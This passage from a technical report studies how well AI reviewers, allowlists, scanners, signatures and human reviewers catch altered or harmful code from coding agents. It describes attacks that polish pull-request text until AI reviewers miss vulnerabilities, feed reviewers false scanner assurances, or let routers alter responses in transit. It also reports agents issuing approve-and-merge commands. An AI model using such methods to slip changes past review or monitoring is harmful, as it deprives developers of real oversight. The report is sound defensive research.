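| Kimi-2.7 Code | 49.9 (41.0) | 40.3 (49.2) | 42.8 (53.2) | 44.4 (51.7) |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 64.0 (14.9) | 51.1 (15.8) | 51.8 (20.4) | 50.8 (19.6) |
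| Average hit rate of the four AI reviewers | 60.1 | 45.5 | 44.5 | 43.5 |

The allowlist blocked 31% to 44% of the harmful actions, and the AI reviewers blocked 39% to 64%. The reviewers' hit rate fell by an average of 16.6 percentage points from L1 to L4. Most of that drop, 14.6 points, occurred between L1 and L2, before any explanations were polished.

The one-point change in the AI reviewers' average doesn't establish whether polishing the agent's explanation fools them. The paper doesn't list the explanation among the things the reviewers received, so they may not have seen it. The allowlist's results also give a reason to distrust small differences between levels. The allowlist ignores explanations entirely, yet its hit rate was 13 points lower at L3 than at L2. Something besides the wording must have differed between those runs, and the paper doesn't identify it.

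The figures in parentheses show how often a block was a mistake. DeepSeek-V4-Flash at L1 blocked 745 harmful actions and 74 harmless ones, so 74 of its 819 blocks (9.0%) were mistaken. Kimi-2.7 Code at L3 blocked 513 harmful actions and 582 harmless ones, so more than half of its blocks were mistaken. At L1, Kimi blocked more harmless actions and fewer harmful ones than any of the other three reviewers.

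Interruptions per session may be easier to interpret than these shares. The 74 mistaken blocks come to about one in every 16 sessions, and the 582 to about one in every two. Every session in the trial contained a harmful action, but very few ordinary sessions do, so nearly all blocks in daily use would be mistaken.

The trial has several limits that matter for human review:

- No person judged any of the actions. The researchers left out Claude Code's manual approval mode because it depends on human decisions, so the complete failure of the agents' own settings doesn't show what a developer would have refused.
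- Edits to existing files never reached the AI reviewers, and so 49 of the 400 harmful actions counted as misses from the start. Without them, the reviewers' hit rates would have been about 45% to 73%.
- Each action ran once on each task, and there were only three tasks.

The pagination change is an edit to an existing file. None of these reviewers would have had a chance to object to it.

### AI reviewers that read the whole change

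Other AI reviewers work on the pull request, where they receive every changed line. *GitHub's Copilot Code Review* (Amro and Alalfi, 2025) tested one of these, Copilot's review feature, while it was in preview, using code from seven collections of known vulnerabilities. The feature made fewer than 20 comments in total, most of them about spelling or minor style. It reviewed 1,011 files in WebGoat, a deliberately insecure teaching application, and made one comment, about a typing error.

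Some of those pull requests contained hundreds of files, which would be hard for any reviewer, but others had about ten, and Copilot missed the flaws there too. Results also varied between attempts. One project received no comments the first time and seven on resubmission, including a few about passwords and input checks. The paper names CodeQL as its baseline but reports no counts for it, so the test can't show that a scanner would have done better.

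Newer reviewers detect planted attacks much more often. *PRWeaver* (2026) reports detection rates of 51% to 65% for Copilot's code review and 58% to 79% for Claude Code, and *CyberDual* (2026) reports 85% to 91% for three reviewers based on Claude Code and Codex. The 2025 result no longer describes the product accurately.

Hit rates are even lower when the wrong code looks reasonable. Shen and colleagues had three Claude 5.5 models review the same 90 agent-written patches to Django, a Python web framework, at low, medium and high effort. All had passed the benchmark's tests, but 55 were wrong according to stricter tests and a later check of the labels. The reviewers could read the whole repository, run commands and write their own tests.

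The hit rate ranged from 22% for Haiku, the smallest model, at low effort to 55% for Opus, the largest, at high effort. False-alarm rates were between 6% and 20%. Two of the three authors work at Trust My Bot, which makes a review gate of this kind, but the paper concludes that no setting is a strong gate.

Opus caught more of the 55 wrong patches at higher effort settings, but nearly all of the gain came between low and medium. It caught 18 at low effort, 29 at medium and 30 at high. Haiku at high effort caught 27 for less than a cent per review, compared with about nine cents for Opus at medium. Every review in which the model skipped its reasoning step ended in approval. A team using an AI reviewer should therefore check its effort setting, because an approval at low effort may have involved almost no scrutiny.

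Some of the missed patches may not have deserved rejection. A model later classified the 55 wrong patches and judged that the bug report didn't require the tested behavior in 32 cases and clearly required it in only 6. Opus at medium or high effort caught 5 of those 6, but six patches are far too few for a reliable rate.

The reviewers' comments may be more useful than their verdicts. Of the 290 reviews that approved a wrong patch, 111 described the tested defect. The prompt told reviewers to reject a patch only for an unmet requirement or a functional defect that mattered, and to treat remarks about security or performance as feedback. Under those instructions, a reviewer could mention that the page limit was gone and still approve the change.

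A team that displays only a green tick would never see that comment. Fixing this takes little effort. Someone should read the comments on approved changes, and the AI reviewer should be prompted to reject changes that remove a check without explanation.

### Assurances that an AI reviewer accepts

Many teams give an AI reviewer the scanner's results as well as the code. This is sensible when the results are right, but the reviewer can adopt the scanner's mistakes. Liu and Gao (2026) tested this in *Trusting the Tool* by giving models vulnerable and repaired versions of C and C++ functions, along with notes from an analyzer, some of which they had made false.

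False notes that a missing check was present lowered the models' detection of real vulnerabilities by up to 19 percentage points, compared with true notes about the same operations. False notes that an existing check was missing never significantly lowered accuracy. The models tended to look for the check and find it. They apparently examined warnings more closely than reassurances, which is a weakness in reviewers meant to catch alterations.

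Telling the reviewer to be more skeptical didn't reliably help. Checking each note against the code in a separate step and showing the reviewer which notes had failed worked better. When the reviewer was given false assurances, this raised accuracy by 12 points for one model. A second model gained about half as much, which could have been due to chance.

A polished explanation can contain the same kind of assurance, such as a claim that another component now enforces the page limit. Liu and Gao report that Alexopoulos and colleagues hid 32 of 33 real vulnerabilities from AI review systems by repeatedly refining misleading pull request text, although crude versions could raise suspicion. Thornton tested 100 samples and found that misleading code comments had no significant effect on leading models. The results may differ because Alexopoulos and colleagues adjusted the text until it worked,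 as someone determined to get a change through review would also do.

Another study they summarize found that withholding comments the AI reviewer couldn't verify was a better defense than telling it to distrust them. This matches the advice for human readers to start from the request and the diff, but it is easier to apply to an AI reviewer because a team can simply leave the description out. Shen and colleagues withheld the coding agent's messages in their trial, so their hit rates don't show how the reviewers would have performed with a persuasive explanation.

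### Alarms in ordinary agent pull requests

An alteration can also trigger a warning and still get through if the warning resembles others that the team has learned to ignore. In *Trust but Verify?*, Sakib, Banik and Jadliwala (2026) found at least one security smell, a pattern that suggests a risk without proving a flaw, in 38.9% of 4,022 pull requests by coding agents.

Sakib and colleagues explain in a poster that they selected changes to high-risk files, such as shell scripts and the configuration of automatic builds, so the 38.9% figure for smells doesn't apply to all agent pull requests. Two language models labeled the changes. In a check against human judgments of 376 file changes, about 91% of the models' flags were correct, and the models found about 78% of the smells.

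Agents may not introduce security smells more often than people do. Kraishan (2026), in *Not All Agents Are Equal*, found that agents' code was less likely than human code to contain one, with an odds ratio of 0.63. The number of alarms makes review difficult. In the study by Sakib and colleagues, the flagged pull requests had between five and six smells each on average. Of all the smells, 82.3% concerned the supply chain, mostly because the project didn't specify the exact version of software it installs, so what it installs can change later.

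An alteration that adds a package without a fixed version would look like thousands of other lines written carelessly but without malice. The scanner would flag it, but a reviewer who had repeatedly dismissed the same warning would probably dismiss it again.

The study found 74 real passwords and keys in the code, about two-thirds of them added by people. Automated and human review together missed 60 of the 74 (81.1%) before the code was merged. Hard-coded passwords are among the most familiar flaws, so these misses probably have more to do with attention than knowledge.

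If a team pinned the versions of all existing packages once, new alerts about unpinned versions would be worth reading again. Until then, it can set the scanner to report only issues that the current change adds. Neither step helps with the page limit, which triggers no alert.

### Why several checks may catch less than expected

Every tool misses some alterations, and how much it helps to use several depends on whether they miss the same ones. Suppose one check misses 40% of alterations and another misses 50%. If the misses are independent, both checks miss 0.4 × 0.5 = 20%. But if the second check misses everything the first one misses, 40% still get through, the same as with the first check alone.

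In general, let a and b be the two miss rates, and let ρ be the correlation between a miss by one check and a miss by the other. The share that gets past both is

m = ab + ρ√(a(1 − a)b(1 − b)).

When ρ = 0, the tools are independent and m = ab. For any ρ, m can't exceed the smaller of a and b. If one tool is good at commands and the other at edits, each tends to catch what the other misses, so ρ can be negative and m lower than ab.

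Shen and colleagues provide a rare measurement of how much AI reviewers' misses overlap. Opus at medium effort missed 26 of the 55 wrong patches, and Haiku at high effort missed 28. They missed 21 of the same patches, compared with about 13 if their misses had been independent. Adding Haiku to Opus would therefore have reduced the number of missed patches from 26 to 21. That is a much smaller reduction than independent misses would have given, but it is worth having at under a cent per review.

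Those counts correspond to a correlation of about 0.57. With the same correlation, two checks that miss 40% and 50% on their own would together miss about 34%. Other pairs of tools may share fewer misses, since these two models come from the same family and had the same prompt. Some of the patches may also have been counted as wrong only because a test was too strict, in which case both models were right to accept them.

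Using both models can also increase false alarms. Opus rejected 2 of the 35 correct patches and Haiku rejected 4. A team that rejects a change whenever either model objects would reject 4 to 6 of the correct patches, or 11% to 17%.

When two tools are tested separately, their combined miss rate can only be estimated within a wide range. In the trial by Fu and colleagues, the allowlist missed 68.9% of the harmful actions at L3, and Qwen3.6-Plus missed 48.2%. Together, they could have missed between 17% and 48%. The true figure may be closer to 48% if the commands that the allowlist blocks, such as downloads from unknown sites, are also the easiest for an AI reviewer to recognize.

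Checks overlap when they rely on the same assumptions or information. In the pagination fix, the tests, the scanner and the allowlist all pass because nobody anticipated that the limit might disappear, so the reviewer learns little more from three passes than from one. An AI reviewer may repeat the scanner's mistakes if it reads the scanner's results, or the human reviewer's mistakes if both read the same description. A team gains more from a test with extreme inputs, an AI reviewer that sees the request but not the description, and a person who asks what the change lets an outsider do.

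### The case for replacing human reviewers

In *The End of Code Review*, Monperrus (2026) argues that mandatory human review has become unnecessary for most changes and that coding agents should review them instead. People would still approve high-risk changes, new kinds of architecture, and code for which the law requires a responsible person. Monperrus argues that agents can serve every purpose of review at lower cost, from finding defects to keeping the team informed. He adds that people who review agents' code tend to approve it because it looks right and passes the tests, and that human review can't keep up with the amount of code agents produce.

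Some evidence supports the criticism of human reviewers. In the experiments with planted flaws, people who weren't told to look for security problems found the less familiar flaws only 3% to 21% of the time. Opus found about half of the wrong Django patches. The tasks were too different for a fair comparison, but these results are no evidence that uninstructed people are better reviewers than Opus.

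The claim about agents' abilities is weaker. Monperrus presents no new experiment and relies heavily on SWE-bench scores, which measure whether an agent can write a patch that passes the tests. Nearly a fifth of these passing patches fail stricter tests. The paper also describes agents' reviews as deterministic, but Copilot's comments changed when Amro and Alalfi resubmitted the same project. Opus, however, gave the same verdict in all 20 of the reviews that Shen and colleagues repeated.

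The paper answers several objections. One is that a model may approve code with a defect it has failed to recognize, where an unsure person would usually speak up. The paper proposes requiring several independent agents to agree. The overlap between Opus and Haiku suggests that this helps less than one would hope, at least with models from one family. Another objection is that a model may overlook the kinds of mistakes it also makes when writing code. For this, the paper recommends specialized security models.

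The most serious objection to relying on AI reviewers to catch altered code is that text inside a pull request can manipulate them. Monperrus acknowledges that no defense fully solves this and that human reviewers don't face the same kind of attack. A good explanation can mislead people too, but someone preparing an alteration can try different wordings on a copy of an AI reviewer as often as they like, which they can't do with a particular colleague.

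The proposal also relies on agents to call in a person when they are uncertain or when a change crosses a risk threshold. An AI reviewer that has accepted a false explanation isn't uncertain, so it has no reason to call anyone. A risk threshold is more promising if it depends on which code has changed. The pagination fix is described as a routine repair, which an agent could approve alone, but it also changes how the server handles a number that any outsider can set. A rule that sends all such changes to a person would apply no matter how well written the description was.

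## Verifying that the output is what the model produced

A reviewer who notices the missing page limit still can't tell from the diff whether the model omitted it or a router deleted it afterwards. Reading, testing and scanning the code only help establish whether it is sound. Confirming that it is what the provider's model produced requires provenance, meaning verifiable evidence of who or what produced an output and whether anyone changed it afterwards.

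Whether the output is what the model produced is a separate question from whether the code is correct, since a genuine response can contain a terrible bug. But provenance checks have a big advantage over review for catching changes made in transit, because nobody has to recognize harmful code. Changing a single character makes the check fail, however plausible the accompanying explanation is.

### How a provider signature works

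A digital signature uses a pair of keys. The provider keeps a private key and uses it to compute a signature for a particular message. Anyone with the matching public key can check that the signature fits the message, but can't produce a valid signature for a different one. DKIM, a similar system for email, lets servers forward a message but exposes any change to its signed parts.

Luo and colleagues adapt the idea to coding agents in a scheme called sign-c. It works roughly like this:

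1. A small program on the developer's machine obtains the provider's public key, along with a rule that responses on this route must have a signature. Both come from the provider's own website or with the program's installer, so the router can't replace them.
2. The agent sends its request through the router, and the model answers.
3. A component on the provider's side extracts the tool calls from the response and computes a hash of them, a short fingerprint that changes if anything in them changes.
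4. The same component signs this hash together with a few details about the request.
5. The router passes on the response and the signature.
6. The program on the developer's machine recomputes the hashes from what it sent and received. It hands the tool calls to the agent only if everything matches the signature.

What the provider signs is

b = ⟨s, t, H(κ(q)), H(κ(c))⟩,

where s identifies the session, t is the turn, q is the request, c is the part of the response that the agent acts on, and H is the hash function. The function κ puts the contents in a standard form, so that a harmless change in spacing doesn't matter.

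If a router adds the edit that removes the page limit, the tool calls no longer match the signed hash, and the program discards the response before the edit reaches the disk.

The other parts of b prevent misuse of genuine signatures. If b left out the session and turn, a router could replay an old response. If it left out the request, a router could ask the model for something else and pass on the signed answer. The rule from step 1 is also needed, because without it a router could delete the signature and the response would look like one from a provider that doesn't sign. A router can still refuse to forward anything, but the developer would notice that.

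The signature does not cover the explanation, so a router could pass on a genuine but faulty edit and delete the warning about it. The scheme would also need an extension for agents that execute code from the text of a response.

In trials, sign-c rejected every altered response, including 353 solutions to programming problems and 58 fixes to Django. The rate of false rejections is more informative, because the cryptography guarantees that altered responses are rejected as long as the private key stays secret. Sign-c rejected none of 694 ordinary responses, but with a sample of that size, the true rate could still be about 0.4%. That would interrupt more than half of all sessions with 200 responses if errors were independent. The scheme added a median of 2.97 milliseconds to model calls that typically took almost 18 seconds. Luo and colleagues ran the signing component themselves on a popular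 open-source router, so the trials don't show how signing would work inside a real provider's systems.

### Honest changes that break a signature

The trial covered reordered fields and changed spacing. It didn't cover streamed responses that a router puts back together, or conversion between providers' formats, and these are probably the hardest cases.

With streaming, the provider sends a response in small pieces while the model is still generating it. A signature over the whole response can only arrive at the end. Xie and colleagues point out that an agent may already have acted on a tool call from an earlier piece by then.

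Guan (2026), in *AEX*, proposes a signed extension to model interfaces that links the pieces in a chain:

c_i = H(c_{i−1}, H(i, p_i)).

Here p_i is the i-th piece and the starting value c_0 depends on the request. If someone changes, drops or reorders a piece, every later value in the chain changes. The provider signs the last value and can also sign checkpoints, so that the client can verify the response up to each checkpoint. If a router cuts the stream short, the final signature never arrives, so the client can detect that the response is incomplete. So far, Guan has tested this only with a prototype and simulated services.

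An agent could also show the text as it arrives and hold back each tool call until a signature covers it. This shouldn't add much delay, since the harness normally needs the complete command before running it.

Conversion is harder to deal with. Many developers use a router because it offers models from several providers in one format, so the router has to rename fields and regroup parts of the output. A signature over the exact original output fails after any such change. Signing only the tool calls in a standard form, as Luo and colleagues do, allows more changes, but a converter that gave a tool call a new identifier would still invalidate the signature.

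In Guan's solution, the converter signs a receipt that links the version it received to the version it sent on. With converted output, the client gets no checkpoints and has to wait for the end of the response. The receipt also doesn't prove that the conversion was correct, so it gives little assurance if the converter is the router that the developer is worried about.

Routers may also add their own instructions to a request, sometimes with the customer's agreement. The provider then signs a request that differs from the one the developer sent. *VeriRouter* (2026) treats this as a separate problem from relaying the response faithfully. It suggests zero-knowledge proofs, which would let a router show that it followed agreed rules without revealing its private instructions.

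Signatures can fail even when nobody has altered the output. Anthropic attaches a signature to its models' thinking blocks, which contain their reasoning, and checks it when the client sends the block back. According to LiteLLM's *v1.63.0* release notes, the router had to fix its streamed responses to include the signature and rename a field to match Anthropic's format. Anthropic's *Elevated errors* (2026) describes a day in January when signatures from one cloud platform could fail on another. During the incident, Anthropic advised against mixing traffic between platforms. A developer who runs into errors like these a few times may well switch the check off.

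### Do major providers sign their responses?

As of late 2026, apparently no major provider signed its responses in a way that customers could check. Liu and colleagues wrote in April that no provider enforced cryptographic integrity between the client and the model, and Luo and colleagues found the same in May.

The signatures on thinking blocks come closest to an exception, but customers can't verify them. McCanna points out in *The text in Claude Code’s “Extended Thinking” output is not authentic* that Anthropic holds the key, which never reaches the developer's machine.

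Anthropic has since made its check stricter for some accounts, so that the API returns an error if anyone has modified the instructions, tools or messages that came before an earlier thinking block. This could expose some tampering with a session's history. But the provider sees the history only with the next request, by which time the agent may already have run an altered command, and a router could restore the original text before forwarding the history.

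The evidence isn't conclusive. The two direct statements date from April and May, so a provider could have introduced signatures since then without attracting much attention, or could have a private arrangement with a large customer. Song (2026) wrote in *FlashProve-Next* in November that customers of closed models couldn't verify which model had answered them. But verifying the model requires a stronger guarantee than a signature on the response, so a provider could have been signing responses even if Song was right.

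In *Feature request*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a user asks for signed responses. Another user replies that OpenAI's models run on thousands of servers, some of them belonging to other companies, which is too many places to keep a secret key. The first user suggests a separate signing service with tighter access, which seems workable. But the second user also doubts that signing would make OpenAI any money, and this may be the bigger obstacle.

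### A router in attested hardware

Xie and colleagues secure the router, so the provider doesn't need to cooperate. In their design, called AEGIS, only one part of the router can read messages, and it runs in an enclave, an area of a computer that the machine's owner can't look into or change. The hardware can produce an attestation, a signed statement that identifies the program in the enclave by a hash of its code.

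1. The router's operator publishes the source code of the enclave program and records the release in a public log.
2. The developer, or someone they trust, reviews the code, builds the program from it and saves the resulting hash.
3. At the start of a session, a helper program on the developer's machine requests an attestation. It checks the hash, a random number chosen for this session, and the certificate of the encrypted connection.
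4. If all three are right, the helper sends the request, encrypted so that only the enclave can read it.
5. The enclave forwards the request to one of the provider addresses fixed in its code and returns the response unchanged.

The attestation proves to the client that a particular program is at the other end of the connection, but not that the program is harmless. Someone has to review the code to establish that, so the researchers kept the trusted part to 851 lines.

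To test whether such a review is realistic, they planted ten violations of the design's rules in a small version of the code. Codex found eight and Claude Code found all ten, and neither flagged the clean version. This is encouraging for such short code, although someone hiding a flaw would probably try harder. The reviewing agent also needs its own trustworthy connection, since a malicious router could change its verdict.

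The developer still has to trust the provider, its model, the hardware (in this case Amazon's Nitro platform) and the public certificate system. The researchers exclude attacks that extract secrets from the hardware by indirect means, and a falsely issued certificate could allow someone to impersonate the provider. The operator can also still see the size and timing of messages, which might be enough to reconstruct some of the text.

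The researchers tried the four types of attack that Liu and colleagues had described, including changes made only under certain conditions. All four worked on an ordinary router and failed against AEGIS. For small requests, AEGIS added a median of 5.7 milliseconds. The same relay without an enclave added 3.7, so the enclave accounted for about 2.0 of those milliseconds. The added time rose to 52 milliseconds for a 1-megabyte request and 183 for a 4-megabyte one. Requests in long coding sessions can be large, but even these delays are short compared with the model's response time.

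AEGIS can't convert message formats, because the enclave has to pass messages on unchanged. It also requires the router's operator to take part, which a malicious operator has no reason to do. The protection therefore depends on developers refusing to use routers that can't provide an attestation.

Signatures would be more useful to a colleague who reviews the pull request later. If the developer saved the request, the response and the signature, the colleague could check them at any time. AEGIS protects the live connection and leaves no such record. A saved signature would still cover only the model's edits, so the colleague would also have to confirm that those edits together produce the diff.

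### Direct connections and response logs

Until providers sign their responses, the simplest protection is to connect to the provider directly. No router can then alter the response, and the connection's ordinary encryption shows that it came from the provider's servers. The developer loses the router's benefits, such as lower prices or access from a blocked region.

Developers who run their own router avoid relying on an untrusted operator, but the router software itself can still be compromised. Help Net Security reported that in March 2026 attackers inserted malicious code into LiteLLM that could access every request and response on the affected systems.

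Many companies can host the same model when its weights are public, so it is less clear who the provider is. Network Security Magazine's *OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft* reports that the security firm Dragos placed fake credentials in about two million prompts and caught someone using them. OpenRouter, which forwards requests to many hosts, removed three of them. The thieves read the prompts and aren't known to have altered any responses, but someone with that much access to a host might also be able to alter them. A signature from the host wouldn't necessarily reveal the change.

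Some developers may prefer to keep an append-only log, which accepts new entries but doesn't let anyone quietly change old ones. Liu and colleagues tested such a log as a client-side defense. Like an agent's session log, it contains whatever arrived, so it doesn't detect an alteration by itself. It becomes useful once someone discovers that a router is malicious, because the team can then look up every command that came through it.

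Comparing the log with the provider's own copy would be much better. The forum user who asked for signatures mentions that OpenAI can store responses for the requesting project to retrieve later. A developer who uses their own OpenAI account through a router could, in principle, fetch the stored request and response directly from OpenAI and compare both with the log. This check would come too late to keep a command from running, but it could still prevent a merge. It wouldn't work if the router made the request from its own account.

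Developers could also find signs of alteration in their bill. Luo and colleagues note that polishing takes an extra model call, which roughly doubles the number of tokens (the units of text that providers charge for) used on that turn. If the router makes this call through the developer's account, the extra usage should appear there.

### Testing which model an interface serves

Statistical tests address a different kind of dishonesty, where a service advertises one model and uses another. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, compare two sets of responses to the same prompts, one from the interface in question and one from a trusted copy of the model. The test that worked well for them rests on a quantity called the maximum mean discrepancy, whose square is

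D = E[k(x, x′)] + E[k(y, y′)] − 2E[k(x, y)].

Here x and x′ are responses from the trusted copy, y and y′ are responses from the interface, and k measures how similar two texts are. If both sources serve the same model, responses are as similar across the two sets as within them, and D is zero. A D too large to be due to chance suggests that something differs.

*From Models to Services* (2026) reports that the test had a median power (its hit rate) of 77.4% over a range of distortions, with an average of only ten samples per prompt. According to that survey, a customer can run the test alone, but needs the model's weights to verify which model the interface serves. With a closed model, a customer can only compare the provider's interface with that interface's earlier responses. Someone checking a router can do better by collecting the trusted samples directly from the provider.

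*Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) applied an equality test to three unofficial services that claimed to offer well-known models. One service's versions of GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5 differed detectably from the official ones on two sets of exam questions. Guan reports that almost 46% of the interfaces in this audit failed a related check, meant to identify a model from its characteristic answers. According to the audit, passing the equality test doesn't certify a service as faithful, because the test covers only the sampled prompts.

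Such tests are a poor way to find altered code because a router that changes only an occasional command could pass them, just as it could pass a spot check. A failed test doesn't prove that anyone tampered with the code, because a compressed version of the right model can also produce different responses.

| Measure | Who has to take part | What it does | When it works |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provider signature | Provider and developer | Detects any change to the signed tool calls | Before the agent acts |
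| Attested router | Router operator and developer | Detects a router that isn't running the reviewed code | Before the request leaves the developer's machine |
| Direct connection | Developer | Removes the router | From the first request |
| Log of responses | Developer | Shows which commands arrived | After something has raised suspicion |
| Comparison with the provider's copy | Provider and developer | Detects a changed response | After the agent acts, possibly before a merge |
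| Statistical test | Developer | Detects a different model or configuration | After collecting enough samples |

### What a genuine response can still contain

A provider signs whatever its model writes, including accidental bugs and harmful code from a model that was poisoned or that followed instructions planted in a file. A signature that also covers the request doesn't help with planted instructions, because the agent really did send them as part of the request.

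A signature also doesn't prove which model the provider used, only that the provider vouches for the response. Some researchers are working on mathematical proofs that a particular model produced a given output. *From Models to Services* describes one such system, zkLLM, which takes up to 15 minutes per proof for models of up to 13 billion parameters. That is far too slow for an agent that needs hundreds of responses in a session. Song proposes a method meant to work with providers' normal systems. But even a fast proof would show only that the right model had run, so it wouldn't help if that model were poisoned.

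Provenance checks also do not cover what a genuine command brings in. If the model's output includes a command to install a package, the signature covers the package's name but not its contents.

Even so, a valid signature would help someone who had found the missing page limit, because it would rule out the router as the cause. They could then look at what the agent had read during the session, starting with any file that mentions page sizes. If they found nothing, the most likely explanation would be an ordinary mistake by the model.

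## Setting the amount of review and measuring what it detects

Signatures, tests and scanners leave some changes that only a person can judge. How many of these changes a team should review, and how closely, depends on how much code arrives, how long it takes to read, and how often reviewers catch alterations. The team can measure how often they catch alterations by planting flaws.

### More code than reviewers can read

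*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers at a software company whose chief technology officer had told them to double their output with AI. Between early 2025 and April 2026, the average number of pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 to 44.3 a month.

Suppose a reviewer who reads 400 lines an hour used to receive 2,000 changed lines a day, which took 5 hours to read. At 2.09 times the volume, the reading takes 10.5 hours, more than a working day. This estimate may be too low, because the median pull request at the company also grew, from 35 lines to 61.

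The company's pull requests grew by a factor of 3.1 and its reviewers by a factor of 1.5, so there were about twice as many pull requests per reviewer. The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share on which a person wrote a review comment fell from 39% to 21%. The share with an automated AI review rose from about 19% to 84%.

People were doing at least as much reviewing as before. The median reviewer still wrote about three commented reviews a month, and the total number of pull requests grew so much that more of them received human review, even though the share fell from 89% to 68%. But the share without human review rose from 11% to 32%, so the number of such pull requests rose roughly ninefold, if the baselines are comparable.

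The share of pull requests that undid earlier ones didn't rise, which He and colleagues take as evidence against a sudden drop in quality. That seems fair for bugs that people notice quickly, but a missing page limit may cause no trouble for months and so could easily not show up in this figure. The company had unlimited AI budgets, and the researchers regard its gains as an upper bound for the industry.

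### How many agent changes go without human review

*These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) found no recorded review for 61.4% of 33,596 pull requests by agents on GitHub. AI tools were the only reviewers for 58.8% of the rest, so a person took part in reviewing about 16% of the total.

In repositories that had both agents' and people's pull requests, human participation was similar by the paper's counts, at 30.1% for agents' and 30.8% for people's, but the reviewers' comments differed. About 26% of human comments on agents' pull requests were instructions to an AI tool, such as telling it to fix a failed check, compared with under 2% on people's. Someone can therefore appear in the review record without having evaluated the code.

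Those figures include unmerged pull requests. Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, looked at merged ones and found that the share of agents' pull requests that no human reviewed fell from over 50% in mid-2025 to around 14% by early 2026, about the same as for people's. Yet for 40.1% of the agents' pull requests, the only person who examined the code was the developer who had invoked the agent. Agents' code gets more independent review than people's if that developer counts as an independent reviewer, but less if they count as the author.

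Other counts vary as widely. *On Autopilot?* (2026) reports that 79.0% of merged pull requests by people working with AI had no review or comment from anyone else. *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026) found no visible feedback loop and no commits by reviewers in 79.1% of 364 merged agent pull requests, although the same would be true if a reviewer had read the code carefully and had no objections. But in the five repositories examined in *Merged, Not Measured* (2026), 89% of agents' pull requests and 95% of people's had a review or comment from another account.

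*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) covered open-source AI projects up to June 2026. People reviewed about 80% of pull requests that showed no sign of AI use. The review rate was typically 8.1 points lower for pull requests that did show signs of it, but this gap disappeared after weighting by contributor. For accounts that merged at least 300 pull requests in a quarter, the review rate fell below 30%. Comments per thousand lines fell to 36% of their early-2024 level for AI-assisted code and 46% for other code. The amount of code may therefore affect review more than who wrote it.

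A team that counts approvals should also check that people gave them. *Who Approved This?* (2026), a study of a fintech startup, found commands in agents' transcripts that approved and merged pull requests. The transcripts show that an agent issued the commands, but not who decided that it should issue them.

### Habit or better code?

Reviewers may become less careful as they get used to an agent. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten agent pull requests. These reviewers approved 30.1% of the pull requests in the first half of their reviews and 36.8% in the second half. Their inline comments fell from 1.01 per review in the first tenth of their reviews to 0.79 in the last tenth. Approval of human-written pull requests in the same repositories fell over roughly the same months, so the change wasn't a general move toward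 leniency.

The researchers favor habituation as the explanation, arguing that reviewers with good reason to trust the agents would still have inspected the code as deeply. But comments often report problems, so better code would attract fewer of them even from a careful reader. The agents received updates during the study, and the researchers had no measure of code quality, so they acknowledge they can't rule out that reviewers were responding sensibly to better code.

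Their result seems to conflict with Agarwal and colleagues' finding that unreviewed merges declined. Both could be right if more pull requests now get a human review but each review is shallower.

### Extra scrutiny for security changes

Maintainers seem to take longer over security-related changes. *Security in the Age of AI Teammates* (Siddiq, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) identified 1,293 security-related pull requests by agents. Maintainers merged 61.5% of those they closed, compared with 77.3% of the agents' other pull requests. The security-related ones took a median of 3.9 hours to close and drew an average of 2.5 comments, compared with under 7 minutes and 1.0 comments for the others.

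Much of the difference in merge rates comes from the size of the pull requests, which the researchers measured by description length. Among pull requests with descriptions of up to 69 words, maintainers merged about 85% of both kinds and closed both within minutes. Among those with longer descriptions, the merge rates still differed by 6.8 percentage points.

The pagination fix would probably get no extra scrutiny. Its short description calls it a bug fix, so a maintainer skimming titles has no reason to read the code more closely.

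### Approval prompts

Approval prompts require many more decisions than pull requests do. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts. An earlier Anthropic post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, gave 93%.

Anthropic takes the high approval rate as a sign that many users click through without reading. The rate alone is weak evidence of this, since most commands are harmless and even a perfect reviewer would approve nearly all commands. Users do reject 39% of the plans Claude proposes, but people can reject a plan because they prefer another approach, which is rarely a reason to refuse a single command.

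The same post reports better evidence from a trial in which 1,053 paid testers did coding work in a test environment. One permission prompt in each session showed a clearly dangerous command, which never ran. The testers didn't know what the study was measuring, and 143 (13.6%) refused the command. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic's automatic classifier blocked 937 of the same commands (89%).

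Anthropic was testing its own product. The testers had no project of their own to protect, so developers at work may do better. The post gives no false-alarm rate for the testers. These limitations are unlikely to fully explain such a low hit rate for plainly dangerous commands. People refused only 6 commands that the classifier had allowed, so using both would have raised the number caught from 937 to 943.

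Other research suggests why. Practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described clicking through familiar prompts and sometimes skipping review when short of time. The prompts can also be uninformative. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of a request to run a setup script, which looks routine, but approving it permits whatever the script contains. Of the 290 reports collected for that paper, 80 involved automatic approval and 31 involved prompts that didn't make clear how files would be affected.

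### Each action, every diff, or a sample

| | Approving each action | Reading every diff | Sampling by risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| When a person looks | Before the action | Before the merge | Before the merge |
| What sets the workload | Number of prompts | Number of changed lines | Time the team sets aside |
| Likely failure | Approving from habit | Reading too fast | Skipping an altered change that seemed safe |
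| The pagination edit | Usually causes no prompt | Visible in the diff | Visible if the team's rule selects the change |

It makes sense to reserve approval of individual actions for commands that nobody can undo. A sandbox, which restricts what a command can reach, can remove the need for approval of many others. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) cites Anthropic's figure that sandboxing reduced Claude Code's approval prompts by 84%. With fewer prompts, people might read each one more carefully.

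Reading every diff is best if there is time. A reviewer with 10.5 hours of reading and only 5 hours to do it could read everything at twice the speed, but would probably understand less of it. Alternatively, they could read a random sample of about 48% of the changes at normal speed. If they catch 60% of the alterations they read, they would catch about 29% of all alterations.

Sampling by risk can catch more alterations. Suppose a fifth of the code handles outside input, passwords or permissions, and contains 70% of the alterations. Reading all of that fifth takes 2.1 hours, which leaves 2.9 hours to read about 35% of the other code, chosen at random. The reviewer then catches 48% of all alterations in the same 5 hours.

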